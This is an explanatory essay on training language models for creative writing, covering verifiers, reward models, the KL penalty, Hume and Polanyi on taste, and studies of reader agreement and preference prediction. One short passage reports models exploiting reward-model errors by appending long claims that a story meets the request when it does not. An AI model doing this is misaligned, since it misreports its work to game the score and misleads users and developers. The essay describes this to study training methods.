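# Training language models on creative work: why taste has no answer key, and how reward models stand in for it

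## Checkable tasks, judged tasks, and how models are trained on each

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Later they train it to answer well, which requires a way to score its answers. A short program can score the answers to some requests, but stories, poems and other creative work can only be judged by readers, who disagree with one another and often cannot explain their judgments.

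### A sum and a story

Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of 14, 9 and 31. A program can take the last number in the reply and compare it with 54. If they match, the answer is correct, however the model reached it.

Now suppose the user types "write a short story about a lost key". A program can count the words, confirm that "key" appears and detect whether the text is in English. But "I lost my key" repeated a hundred times passes all of these checks, and so does a very good story. Such checks catch some failures but miss most of what a reader cares about.

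A verifier is a program or fixed procedure that decides whether an output is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model shows its additions and puts its final answer, 77, inside a marked box. A text search extracts the number, and the model scores 1 if it matches the known answer. For computer programs, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code on inputs with known results. For instance, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers has to return 55 when the input is 10. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

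A task can be checkable whether it has one right answer, like a sum, or many, like a programming task, where a single set of tests can accept every correct solution. A story prompt also has many good answers. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford project on judging fiction, points out that writers can answer the same prompt with different and equally valid stories. But nobody can write down a procedure that accepts the good stories and rejects the rest, so stories can't be checked the way programs can.

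Many tasks fall between these two cases. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a spectrum with mathematics and code at one end and creative writing and long conversations at the other. Questions from many school and university subjects sit in the middle, because they have reference answers but a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

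Lambert shows what the far end looks like in practice. In February 2025 he asked two leading models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and he prints the results side by side without naming which model wrote which. Both poems answer the request. One rhymes throughout in neat couplets, while the other is looser and makes a joke of the goldfish's three-second memory. He asks which is better and offers no answer, since there is none to look up. (The two poems have the same title, and both call the fish "bright and bold", although the models come from different companies.)

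### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next token from the ones before it. This gives it most of its knowledge and its command of language, but it does not yet answer questions reliably. Lambert gave the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had only been pretrained. It completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. This makes sense for a model trained only to continue web pages. Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

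The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers, again by predicting one token after another. To teach a model to write stories, developers would show it many good ones. SFT works well for teaching a format or a manner, but the model learns only from text that others wrote. It gets no information about which of its own attempts were better, or about what to avoid.

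Reinforcement learning supplies that information. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it learns a sensible rule that nobody programmed.

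A language model normally gets one reward for its whole answer, so the score for a story of several hundred words doesn't show which sentence earned it. Training has to average over many stories to find what the high-scoring ones have in common.

Developers can also train a model without an explicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs, which are two texts written for the same prompt with a record of which one was preferred. It adjusts the model directly to make the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, but in its basic form the model learns from a fixed collection of pairs and gets no feedback on new texts it could write during training.

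The best-known early version of the sequence is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 and whose method it reused for ChatGPT. Lambert reports that OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, then preference comparisons on 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Newer recipes still use the methods described above, but they are larger and more complicated. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make its R1 model, and in the last stage it mixed checkable problems with learned preferences. By 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialists for different skills and then using all of them to teach a single model.

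### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a verifier computes the reward. Jia and colleagues define the simplest version as +1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and −1 if it is not. The model attempts each problem several times, training moves it towards the attempts that succeeded, and the cycle repeats, often over the same problems. This is very effective for mathematics and code. A verifier takes very little compute to run and gives the same answer the same score every time. It can still be wrong (a unit test may miss a bug), but Lambert reports that most developers see no need for a learned reward in these domains.

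In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a model that predicts what people prefer. Its predictions can be wrong in ways that the model being trained learns to exploit. Jia and colleagues describe an example from creative writing, in which models append a long explanation of how well the piece meets the user's request, even when it does not.

This difference is probably part of the reason models have improved faster at mathematics than at prose. Lambert's Interconnects essay *Why AI writing is mid* argues that style and writing quality are harder to measure, so developers are less likely to optimise them. He also blames the market, because he thinks no company is ready to give up any ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose. If he is right about the market, a better way of scoring stories would remove only one of the obstacles.

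Having people score stories during training is difficult because there are so many to read. Suppose a developer took 31,000 story prompts, as many as InstructGPT had in its reinforcement learning stage, and the model wrote ten stories for each. If the stories averaged 550 words, as they do in the test set of Fein and colleagues, they would total about 170 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than five years to read them all once. A large team could do it faster, but the scores have to arrive while training is running, because each update slightly changes the model that writes the next batch of stories.

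Human judgments are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgment from a capable language model costs less than a cent. So developers buy a limited number of human judgments and look for a substitute for human readers everywhere else.

### Knowing it when you see it

People who judge writing for a living often say that they know good work when they see it. The phrase comes from *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a 1964 case in which the United States Supreme Court overturned an Ohio conviction for showing *The Lovers*, a French film with one explicit love scene. Justice Brennan applied the Court's existing test and found that the film was not obscene. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result, but he thought the Constitution allowed criminal punishment only for hard-core pornography. He declined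 to define that term and doubted that he could ever do so intelligibly, but he wrote "I know it when I see it" and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

With that phrase, Stewart claimed he could reliably recognize something without stating a definition of it. People remember the missing definition, but the claim also includes reliability, for which he offered no evidence. Two colleagues who dissented had doubts. Chief Justice Earl Warren asked who could define "hard-core pornography" any more clearly than "obscenity". Justice John Marshall Harlan thought that in the end everything depended on how the material happened to strike the particular jurors or judges.

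The lack of a definition is less of a problem for training a model than it was for the Court. A court owes the public a rule that people can follow in advance, while a developer can record readers' verdicts and use them as data. Unreliable verdicts would be a much bigger problem, because if readers' choices between stories followed no pattern, the model would have nothing to learn from them.

The usual stand-in for an answer key is a reward model, a second model that learns from recorded choices to predict which of two texts people would prefer, so developers don't have to define what makes a story good. They generally fit it with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model, then use the reward model's score for a text as the reward.

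A model judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade texts, without training it for that task. It is quick to set up because it needs no new human judgments, but its preferences come from its earlier training.

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a person or a model grades separately. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria range from "exactly five distinct artifacts", which a verifier could almost check, to engaging language that stimulates curiosity. Warren's objection applies to the latter, because "engaging" is hardly easier to define than "good".

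All of these stand-ins make mistakes, and reinforcement learning pushes the writer towards whatever scores well, including texts that the stand-ins overrate. The standard protection is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. Developers keep a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. During training, they compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the writer's texts, and reduce the writer's reward when it assigns a text a much higher probability than the reference model does.

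*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the penalty becomes extremely large for text to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, so the model no longer benefits from writing nonsense that happens to score well with the reward model. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that without any penalty, the model's text loses coherence. Developers choose the size of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the model stays to its starting behavior, including its old habits, and the less freedom it has to pursue a higher score.

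Someone training a model on creative work can therefore follow a fairly natural order. They first work out which parts of a piece of writing a program can check, and collect readers' judgments of the rest. They fit a reward model to those judgments and test whether it has learned anything like taste, or only something that tends to accompany it, such as length. Then they decide what else belongs in the reward and optimise the writing model against it, watching for prose that becomes familiar or showy. They find where the writing has lost variety and try to restore it. Finally, they give the trained model's work to readers.

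## Sorting out what can be checked in a piece of writing

Suppose a user asks for a Shakespearean sonnet, which has fourteen lines, about ten syllables to a line, alternating between unstressed and stressed, and the rhyme scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG. A program can count the lines exactly. It can check the rhymes by looking up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and comparing the sounds from the last stressed vowel onwards. The dictionary also marks stressed syllables, so the program can roughly check the metre.

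Even these checks are sometimes wrong. Shakespeare's Sonnet 116 rhymes "love" with "remove", "come" with "doom" and "proved" with "loved", so a program that uses a modern pronouncing dictionary would reject three of its seven rhymes. Its opening line, "Let me not to the marriage of true minds", also departs from the strict alternation of stresses. A program with looser rules would accept the sonnet, but it would also accept some clumsy ones.

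A sonnet usually also has a turn, where the argument or mood changes, often at the ninth line or the closing couplet. A program can detect that line nine starts with "But", though it can't determine whether the change surprises anyone.

### Why the rest resists checking

Creative writing has no reference answer. If a developer scored new sonnets by their resemblance to a celebrated one, a copy would get the highest score. Scoring them against a large collection of good sonnets would also be unreliable, because the next good one may not resemble any of them.

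A poem's worth also depends on who reads it. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume accepts that beauty lies in the reader's feeling, not in the object, so some differences in taste are blameless. He suggests that a man's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he sees no standard for ranking those preferences. A program that receives only the poem lacks the information about the reader that it would need to judge the poem's worth.

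A text's novelty depends on what was written before it. The first poet to compare a lover's eyes to stars was original in a way that the ten-thousandth was not, even if they used the same words. A program can search a database for copied phrases, but detecting a worn idea in fresh wording is much harder. Novelty also fades with repetition, for example when a language model gives the same striking image to thousands of users.

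A poem's value is not simply the sum of its parts. Hume observes that a critic has to keep all the parts in mind and compare them to judge the whole. His example is the Italian poet Ariosto, who told improbable stories, mixed the comic with the serious and kept interrupting his own narrative. Hume counts all of these as faults, but thinks Ariosto pleases readers anyway through the force of his expression and the variety of his inventions. A checklist that adds a fixed amount for each virtue and subtracts a fixed amount for each fault would judge Ariosto badly, because it assumes that each one matters the same amount in every poem.

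The last reason is that judges recognise more than they can state. *Tacit Knowing* (1962), by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, starts from the fact that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Similarly, we recognise a friend's face at a glance, but almost any description we could give would fit millions of other people. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness of a suspect, and Polanyi notes that even this likeness was only one clue among others. His better-known statement of the idea, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension* (see the reference article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

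Polanyi explains this by the way attention works. When we recognise a face, we attend to the whole and rely on the features without attending to them. If we switch our attention to a single feature, that feature stops working as a clue and looks different. He suggests saying the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound, which makes the meaning fade and finally disappear.

The particulars may still be identifiable. Polanyi accepts that researchers can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that taking a thing apart can deepen our understanding if we then put it back together. So a reader who can't explain why a turn works might be able to explain it after some effort, or someone else might infer the reason from the reader's choices.

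Stated reasons also have a weakness, which Hume describes. All speakers of a language praise elegance and blame affectation, because praise and blame are part of the words' meanings. When critics judge particular works, they discover that they meant different things by these words. Two judges could therefore endorse the same rubric and disagree about every poem they grade with it, which matters if a developer wants to use rubrics in a training reward.

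### Better and worse judges

Hume argues that some readers' verdicts are better than others', even if beauty is in the reader's feeling. He points out that nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton, and compares this to claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thinks the idea that all tastes are equal sounds plausible only when the works are close in quality.

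His main illustration is a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a large barrel. One says that it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says that it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. (Each man noticed only one of the two tastes, so their verdicts together were better than either alone.)

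Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the barrel, but the people laughing at them would have been harder to convince. In literature, general rules drawn from admired works take the place of the key. A critic can show a sceptic a principle at work in poems the sceptic already enjoys, then point to the same principle in the disputed poem. These rules come from observing what has pleased people in many countries and ages. Homer, for example, pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later.

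Hume takes the joint verdict of good judges as the standard of taste. Such judges have good sense and fine perception, have practised on the art in question and compared many works, and have put prejudice aside. Hume holds that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This is his answer to the objection that the standard is circular if we recognise good judges by the books they like.

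That answer works better for some of the qualities than for others. It is fairly easy to establish that a person has read a thousand sonnets, but harder to establish fine perception when there is no key to confirm it, and the test of time can't help with a story a model has just written. Still, a developer only needs readers whose verdicts follow some pattern, which is less than Hume's full standard requires. Finding those readers is part of collecting the judgments.

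### Three ways to predict what people choose

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of readers' judgment anyone could write down. They covered seven domains: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their dataset has 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments, arranged into 42 prediction tasks. They collected choices that people had already made, such as an editor's acceptance, a prize, or votes on a website, instead of asking anyone to compare texts. About 16 million of the judgments are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals of votes and other engagement.

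Mathematics and software belong in the study because people still decide which answer to accept and which solution deserves a prize, even though a proof checker can confirm a proof.

For each task, the researchers built three predictors of which texts people had chosen:

- The programs-only predictor runs a set of fixed programs on each text and learns how to weigh their results.
- The stated-criteria predictor adds rubrics. A model judge reads the text with one criterion at a time and grades it 1, 0.5 or 0, or reports that the criterion doesn't apply. The criteria for stories include reading aloud without stumbles and having enough small tensions to keep the reader turning pages.
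- The full model is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the texts themselves and the record of which ones people chose. Nobody tells it what to look for. (Some versions also receive the criterion scores, and the researchers select among the versions on held-back data.)

If the full model predicts better than the stated criteria, the difference is called the articulability gap. The difference between the stated criteria and the programs is called the verifiability gap.

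The programs are cruder than the names of their criteria suggest. One of the strongest for stories, a stand-in for plot structure, gives 40% of its weight to length, 30% to the number of paragraphs and 30% to whether words ending in "-ed" or "-ing" stay about as frequent after the opening third. "I lost my key" repeated a hundred times would score about 0.80 out of a possible 0.94 if it were split into 25 paragraphs. Spangher and colleagues include the program as an example of what such a check can't measure.

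They also audited all 940 of their program measurements. Only 17 establish a definite fact about an item, such as whether a software change passes its tests, and all 17 are in software. Nearly all the others are surface statistics like length and vocabulary. They tried to build stricter checks for stories, but these applied to only 0.4% of the texts and predicted no better than chance.

The predictors are compared by their AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly picked text that people chose than to a randomly picked text that they didn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

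### Missing criteria and spurious cues

The stated criteria might do badly only because nobody thought of the right ones, so the researchers used four automated methods to search for more. In one, they show a language model texts that the current predictor got wrong, and the model proposes criteria that would explain the mistakes. They then add those criteria, refit the predictor and repeat. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules.

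They then estimated the value of the criteria they had not found, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If most proposals in the latest round repeat earlier ones, there is probably little left to find. The bound is

remaining value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

where G is the improvement from the last round and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. For instance, if the last round raised the AUC by .004 and a quarter of its proposals were new, the criteria still missing would add at most about .0013. This assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria early, so a rare and very valuable one could escape it. When the researchers stopped their searches early at 30 different points and compared the bound with what later rounds had really added, it held every time.

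The full model has the opposite problem, because it may predict well from cues unrelated to quality. The researchers ran into this with the Wigleaf Top 50, an annual list of very short stories that a guest editor picks from a longlist. They had fetched the winners from live websites and the other longlisted stories from a web archive, so a page's source predicted the winners with an AUC of .90. After they fetched everything from the archive, the AUC of a simple word-frequency model fell from .799 to .541.

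To find such cues, they scrambled texts to see whether a model could still predict the outcome, compared texts that shared a suspected cue, and asked a language model whether each feature reflected the quality of the work or its circumstances. To test this audit, they planted a meaningless footnote mark in 55% of the favoured jokes and 15% of the others, and the audit detected it. They balanced the data to neutralise the most widespread cues, deleted others, such as signatures and automated notices, where they could, and statistically subtracted the effect of the rest from the predictors' scores.

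### A worked example from r/WritingPrompts

On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts, people post prompts and others reply with stories. Spangher and colleagues counted a story as popular if its vote score reached 10, and collected 48,040 popular stories and as many unpopular ones. Popular stories were 1.3 times as long on average, so the researchers balanced the lengths. They removed 1,957 moderators' removal notices that had been included as stories, all in the unpopular group. They put all stories written to the same prompt in the same part of the data, so that the model couldn't memorise which prompts attract votes.

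The results come from 7,008 stories left out of the full model's training data. The stated-criteria predictor had an AUC of .607 with 8 criteria and .665 with 144, against an estimated ceiling of .668. The full model reached .792.

Since a coin toss already gets .5, the researchers subtract that from both figures before comparing them:

share that the stated criteria capture = (.665 − .5) / (.792 − .5) = .165 / .292 ≈ 57%

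So the stated criteria capture about 57% of the preference that the full model can predict. (The formula printed in the paper has a slip. It puts the full model's AUC in the numerator as well as the denominator, which would make the share 100% on every task. The paper's own figure of 57% matches the version above.)

That leaves a gap of 43%, but Spangher and colleagues give a range of 34–43%. The upper end is the uncorrected figure. The lower end seems to come from letting the stated-criteria predictor use the spurious cues too, which raises its AUC from about .67 to .69 and shrinks the gap to roughly 35%. They also made the opposite correction, removing the effect of about 70 spurious cues, which lowered the full model's AUC towards .73. The gap is then only 28% if the stated-criteria predictor stays at .665, although the same removal might lower that predictor's AUC as well. The gap is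 probably real, but its size depends a good deal on the correction.

Some spurious cues may remain. The researchers left in notes such as "edit: thanks for the votes", which writers are more likely to add once a story is popular. They also had no record of who wrote each story, so they couldn't check whether the full model was recognising popular authors by their style. Upvotes are also not the same as quality, since they depend on when a story goes up, who sees it and what this community enjoys.

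Better grading doesn't seem to close the gap. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that the best possible prompts for the model judge would add at most .05 to the AUC, and a perfect judge at most .031. For stories, both improvements together would still leave the criteria at about .75. The researchers also tried several ways of combining the criteria, including some that let one quality matter more when another was present, but none helped. This is some evidence that the gap doesn't come from how the named criteria are combined. The full model was picking up something that the 144 criteria didn't cover.

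Two people read 50 texts from each task that scored highly under the full model but not under the stated criteria, looking for what the texts had in common. For 62% of the texts, the readers pointed to something in the text itself, most often clear writing or a twist. For 22%, they pointed to its relation to other texts, usually its novelty. They could spot these properties but often struggled to describe them further, and attempts to turn the properties into criteria closed no more than .025 of the gap.

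Polanyi's account would lead us to expect something like this, but Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the gap is tacit knowledge. They have only ruled out several other explanations. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, and a good fiction editor might be able to state something the automated search missed.

### Fields that don't fit the pattern

Fiction and academic peer review had the largest gaps, at 34–39%. The stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, although the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. One of the best predictors was whether a joke sets up a false expectation and then overturns it fairly. Relative to the stated criteria, programs did worst in humour. The researchers dropped jokes under 200 characters, about seven in every eight, so the result applies mainly to longer jokes, and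 one-liners might be harder to explain.

Even in mathematics, which has good verifiers, the verifiers may not predict what people choose. On Math Stack Exchange, where people ask questions and mark one answer as accepted, checks of correctness had an AUC of .55 at most. Stated criteria, such as whether every step is justified, reached .65–.66. In a separate task on competition problems, matching the final answer to the key had some predictive value, but none beyond what measurements of how the solution was written already provided. The researchers infer that the writing tends to reflect whether the answer is correct.

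Expert best-of lists showed no articulability gap for fiction. More generally, expert selections were the easiest to put into words and crowd votes the hardest, and gaps tended to grow with the number of people judging. This may be because a small group of experts shares standards that it can state, while a crowd's preferences are more diffuse.

But there may also have been very little to predict. On the Wigleaf task, every story had already made the longlist, so the editor was choosing among good stories, and the word-frequency model was barely better than chance. If neither predictor does much better than chance, the gap between them must be small. Spangher and colleagues found no overall relation between how predictable a task was and the relative size of its gap, which counts against this explanation in general, though it could still be right for fiction.

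### What each predictor would select

The gap would matter in training if the two predictors favoured different texts. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on human stories written to the same prompt. The full model picked the readers' favourite about 6 percentage points more often than the stated-criteria predictor did (95% interval about 1 to 11 points). When the two picked different stories and one of them was the readers' favourite, the full model had picked it about three times in five.

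They then generated 18 new responses to each prompt, using three language models and six sets of instructions, and added responses written by people. Each predictor ranked the whole pool. On average, the full model's top-ranked response came at about the 70th percentile of the stated-criteria ranking, while the top-ranked response by stated criteria came at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. A random pick would average the 50th percentile, so choosing by stated criteria was only slightly better than chance in the full model's ranking. The asymmetry makes sense because the full model can pick up much of what the criteria describe, while the criteria miss part of what the full model has learned.

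For one prompt, about a necromancer, the stated criteria ranked a scene between a master and an apprentice first out of 22 stories. About half of the scene was dialogue, and it got full marks on every criterion for escalation and payoff but none on the two for voice. The full model's top story was a first-person account that began quietly and had no dialogue. It got full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth. Across 7,236 generated stories, those with more escalation, payoff and dialogue tended to score higher on the stated criteria, while those with more rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice scored higher under the full model.

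No readers judged the generated stories, so we don't know which predictor's picks people would have liked more, and both predictors could be wrong. The researchers also left reinforcement learning for future work, and picking one story out of about twenty is much weaker optimisation than updating a writer model thousands of times. Training on the stated criteria might push the writing further towards tidy escalation and payoff, or the KL penalty might hold it back, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

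## Collecting judgments of writing

If written criteria miss part of what readers respond to, a developer has to learn that part from readers' choices. Some choices are found judgments, which people made for their own reasons, such as the votes and prizes that Spangher and colleagues gathered or the Reddit votes behind *LitBench*. Others are elicited judgments, which are answers to a question the developer asked.

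Found judgments are cheap and plentiful, and the people who made them weren't trying to please a researcher. But the developer can't control who saw each text, or show the same readers the same stories in a different order. With elicited judgments, the developer can hide who wrote each text, shuffle the order and ask again later. But they cost more, and people tend to answer even if they had no opinion before being asked.

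### Scores, comparisons and edits

The simplest judgment to ask raters for is a score, say from 1 to 10. Unlike a comparison, a score records whether a text is any good, but raters use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give two stories 5 and 6, and a generous rater would give them 8 and 9. They agree about which story is better. But if the strict rater sees only the better story and the generous rater only the worse one, the better story gets a 6 and the worse one gets an 8.

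Comparisons avoid this because a rater's strictness affects both texts equally, which is the main reason developers usually prefer them. But some raters favour whichever text comes first, so researchers shuffle the order. A comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner was, or whether either text was good.

A rater can also edit a text, and the original and edited versions then form a preference pair. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, argue that this teaches a model more than an ordinary comparison does. Two drafts may differ in dozens of ways, so a preference between them doesn't show which difference mattered, whereas an edited draft differs from the original only where the editor changed it. But editing is slow and requires people who write well, and treating the edited version as the preferred one assumes that their changes are improvements.

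### Who judges, and how long they read

Paid general readers are easy to recruit and closer to the book-buying public than specialists are. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 516 college-educated readers at about $15 an hour for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. The readers compared pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a person and one by a model, and justified each choice in two or three sentences.

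The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Reading two full-length excerpts in that time would require a speed of 1,800 words a minute, so the rule catches people who aren't reading but not people who skim. The written reasons help expose careless raters, but they might also bias choices towards qualities that are easy to explain.

Volunteer voters cost even less. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors type a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, without paying voters or requiring an account. Voters chose their own requests, so they presumably knew what they wanted. But they are self-selected, the site is used heavily in schools, and only about 5% of the prompts concern the arts. The site keeps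 only short-term session identifiers, so its developers can't ask a voter to judge the same pair again a week later.

Editors have experience and something at stake, but they accept or reject work for many reasons. Spangher and colleagues describe a 1975 experiment in which Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, a National Book Award winner, was retyped and sent to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin rejected it but said that several people there had read it "with admiration for writing and style". A dataset of editors' acceptances would count the book as a failure.

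Professional writers can judge prose separately from the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing for a reader study, and paid them $7.50 for each quality comparison. Their shared training might lead them to favour a particular kind of literary prose. They had also written the human excerpts, but none judged their own.

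### How often raters agree

The raw percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two options are equally popular, chance agreement is .5, so readers who agree on 70% of pairs have a kappa of (.7 − .5) / (1 − .5) = .4.

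In the reader study, agreement among the MFA writers had a kappa of .41 on which excerpt was better written and .58 on which was closer to a named author's style. Among the general readers, the kappas were .08 and .10. With evenly split choices, a kappa of .41 corresponds to about 70% agreement and .08 to about 54%.

Agreement is similar or lower for other kinds of writing judgment. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published results, including one in which experts passed or failed 48 stories on points of craft, with a kappa of .39 for plot structure and .27 for coherence. Across 48 studies of reviewers judging manuscripts, the average was .17. Agreement was higher among readers rating the suspense of sentences, at .52–.57 on a related statistic.

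Some recent agreement rates look much higher. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains a model to write stories, reports that pairs of expert annotators agreed on 76.8–84.8% of comparisons, while OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT (2022) agreed about 73% of the time on responses to general instructions. However, the stories came from the trained model and its untrained baseline, and raters agree more easily when the difference in quality is large. If two raters each favoured one model 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs even if their choices were otherwise unrelated.

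Differences in quality between the texts may also explain why one study found high agreement, in apparent contradiction to the low figures. Spangher and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Teenagers' work probably varies a great deal in quality, while two polished literary excerpts may be nearly equal. Agreement can also depend on the individual text. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts agreed more about very short Spanish stories by an expert author than about those by an emerging one, though the study used only a handful of stories.

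### Experts and general readers want different things

General readers' choices can carry information even when agreement among them is low. When the models had only instructions and sample passages to work from, the general readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues picked the AI excerpt as better written in 50–62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The MFA writers' odds of picking it were about an eighth of their odds of picking the human one. Reward models fitted to the two groups' choices would therefore push a writer in different directions.

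After the researchers fine-tuned a model on a single author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts, so the experts weren't simply favoring human authors.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), general readers often explained their judgments by saying that the writing "flows well" or was "easier to follow", even for imitations of David Foster Wallace, whose sentences are famously long. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identifies a group, made up mostly of general readers, whose preferences follow readability and richness of vocabulary. It also points out that in published comparisons of human and AI writing, expert judges tend to favour the human texts, while ordinary readers often favour the AI ones. The quality of the human writers can't fully explain this split, because ordinary readers have preferred AI-generated texts even over Shakespeare.

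Could a developer just average more general readers? The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a panel of *k* readers from the typical correlation *r* between two of them:

panel reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If we use kappa as a rough value for *r*, the 19 general readers who judged each pair in this part of the study, at .08, have a combined reliability of about .62, and the three MFA writers, at .41, have about .68. Three expert judgments cost $22.50, and 19 general readers cost about $24 if each takes five minutes. A developer can therefore get a fairly reliable verdict from either group for roughly the same money. But averaging won't make the general readers' preferences match the experts', so the developer has to decide whom the writing is for.

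### Answers without preferences

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) always have a preference to report. They start from survey research, where Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

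Some people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. In some experiments, people chose one option over another and then rated the rejected one higher. Such preferences contain some information, but they may change with the wording of the question or the occasion.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these problems in two existing datasets of ratings on roughly 100-point scales. PRISM covers chatbot replies, and PluriHarms covers how harmful requests are. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs. They then examined 44 cases where someone had scored an identical prompt and reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

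They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, the model answered a request for a small story about chicken and dumplings with advice on writing a cookbook. The same person gave this answer scores of 100 and 50, perhaps because it was helpful in one way but ignored the request.

In 281 cases from PluriHarms, the same person rated two requests that had the same meaning but different wording. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases, though they were within 15 points in 70.8%. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

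These results show that people often contradict themselves and that wording affects their scores. It is less certain that the cause is a lack of preferences. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so we can't conclude that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. They also assigned the causes by interpretation, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content. The rater who scored a greeting three ways may have had no opinion or been careless.

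Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that time pressure encourages snap judgments and that forced questions produce answers people wouldn't otherwise give. Both claims rest on earlier research, because the experiments don't vary the time available or the freedom to decline. They also don't cover fiction or direct comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete texts can be easier than answering an abstract question. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

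Still, raters seem likely to report preferences they don't have when they compare two competent stories written from the same prompt. A "no preference" button would be a simple precaution, because survey answers shift considerably when people can say they don't know.

### Training on expert edits

An editor who has no opinion about a sentence can leave it alone. To collect edits on a large scale, Chakrabarty and colleagues built LAMP (Language model Authored, Manually Polished). They took published paragraphs, mostly from *New Yorker* fiction, and had a model turn each into a writing instruction. Three language models then wrote responses to the instructions, averaging about 205 words each.

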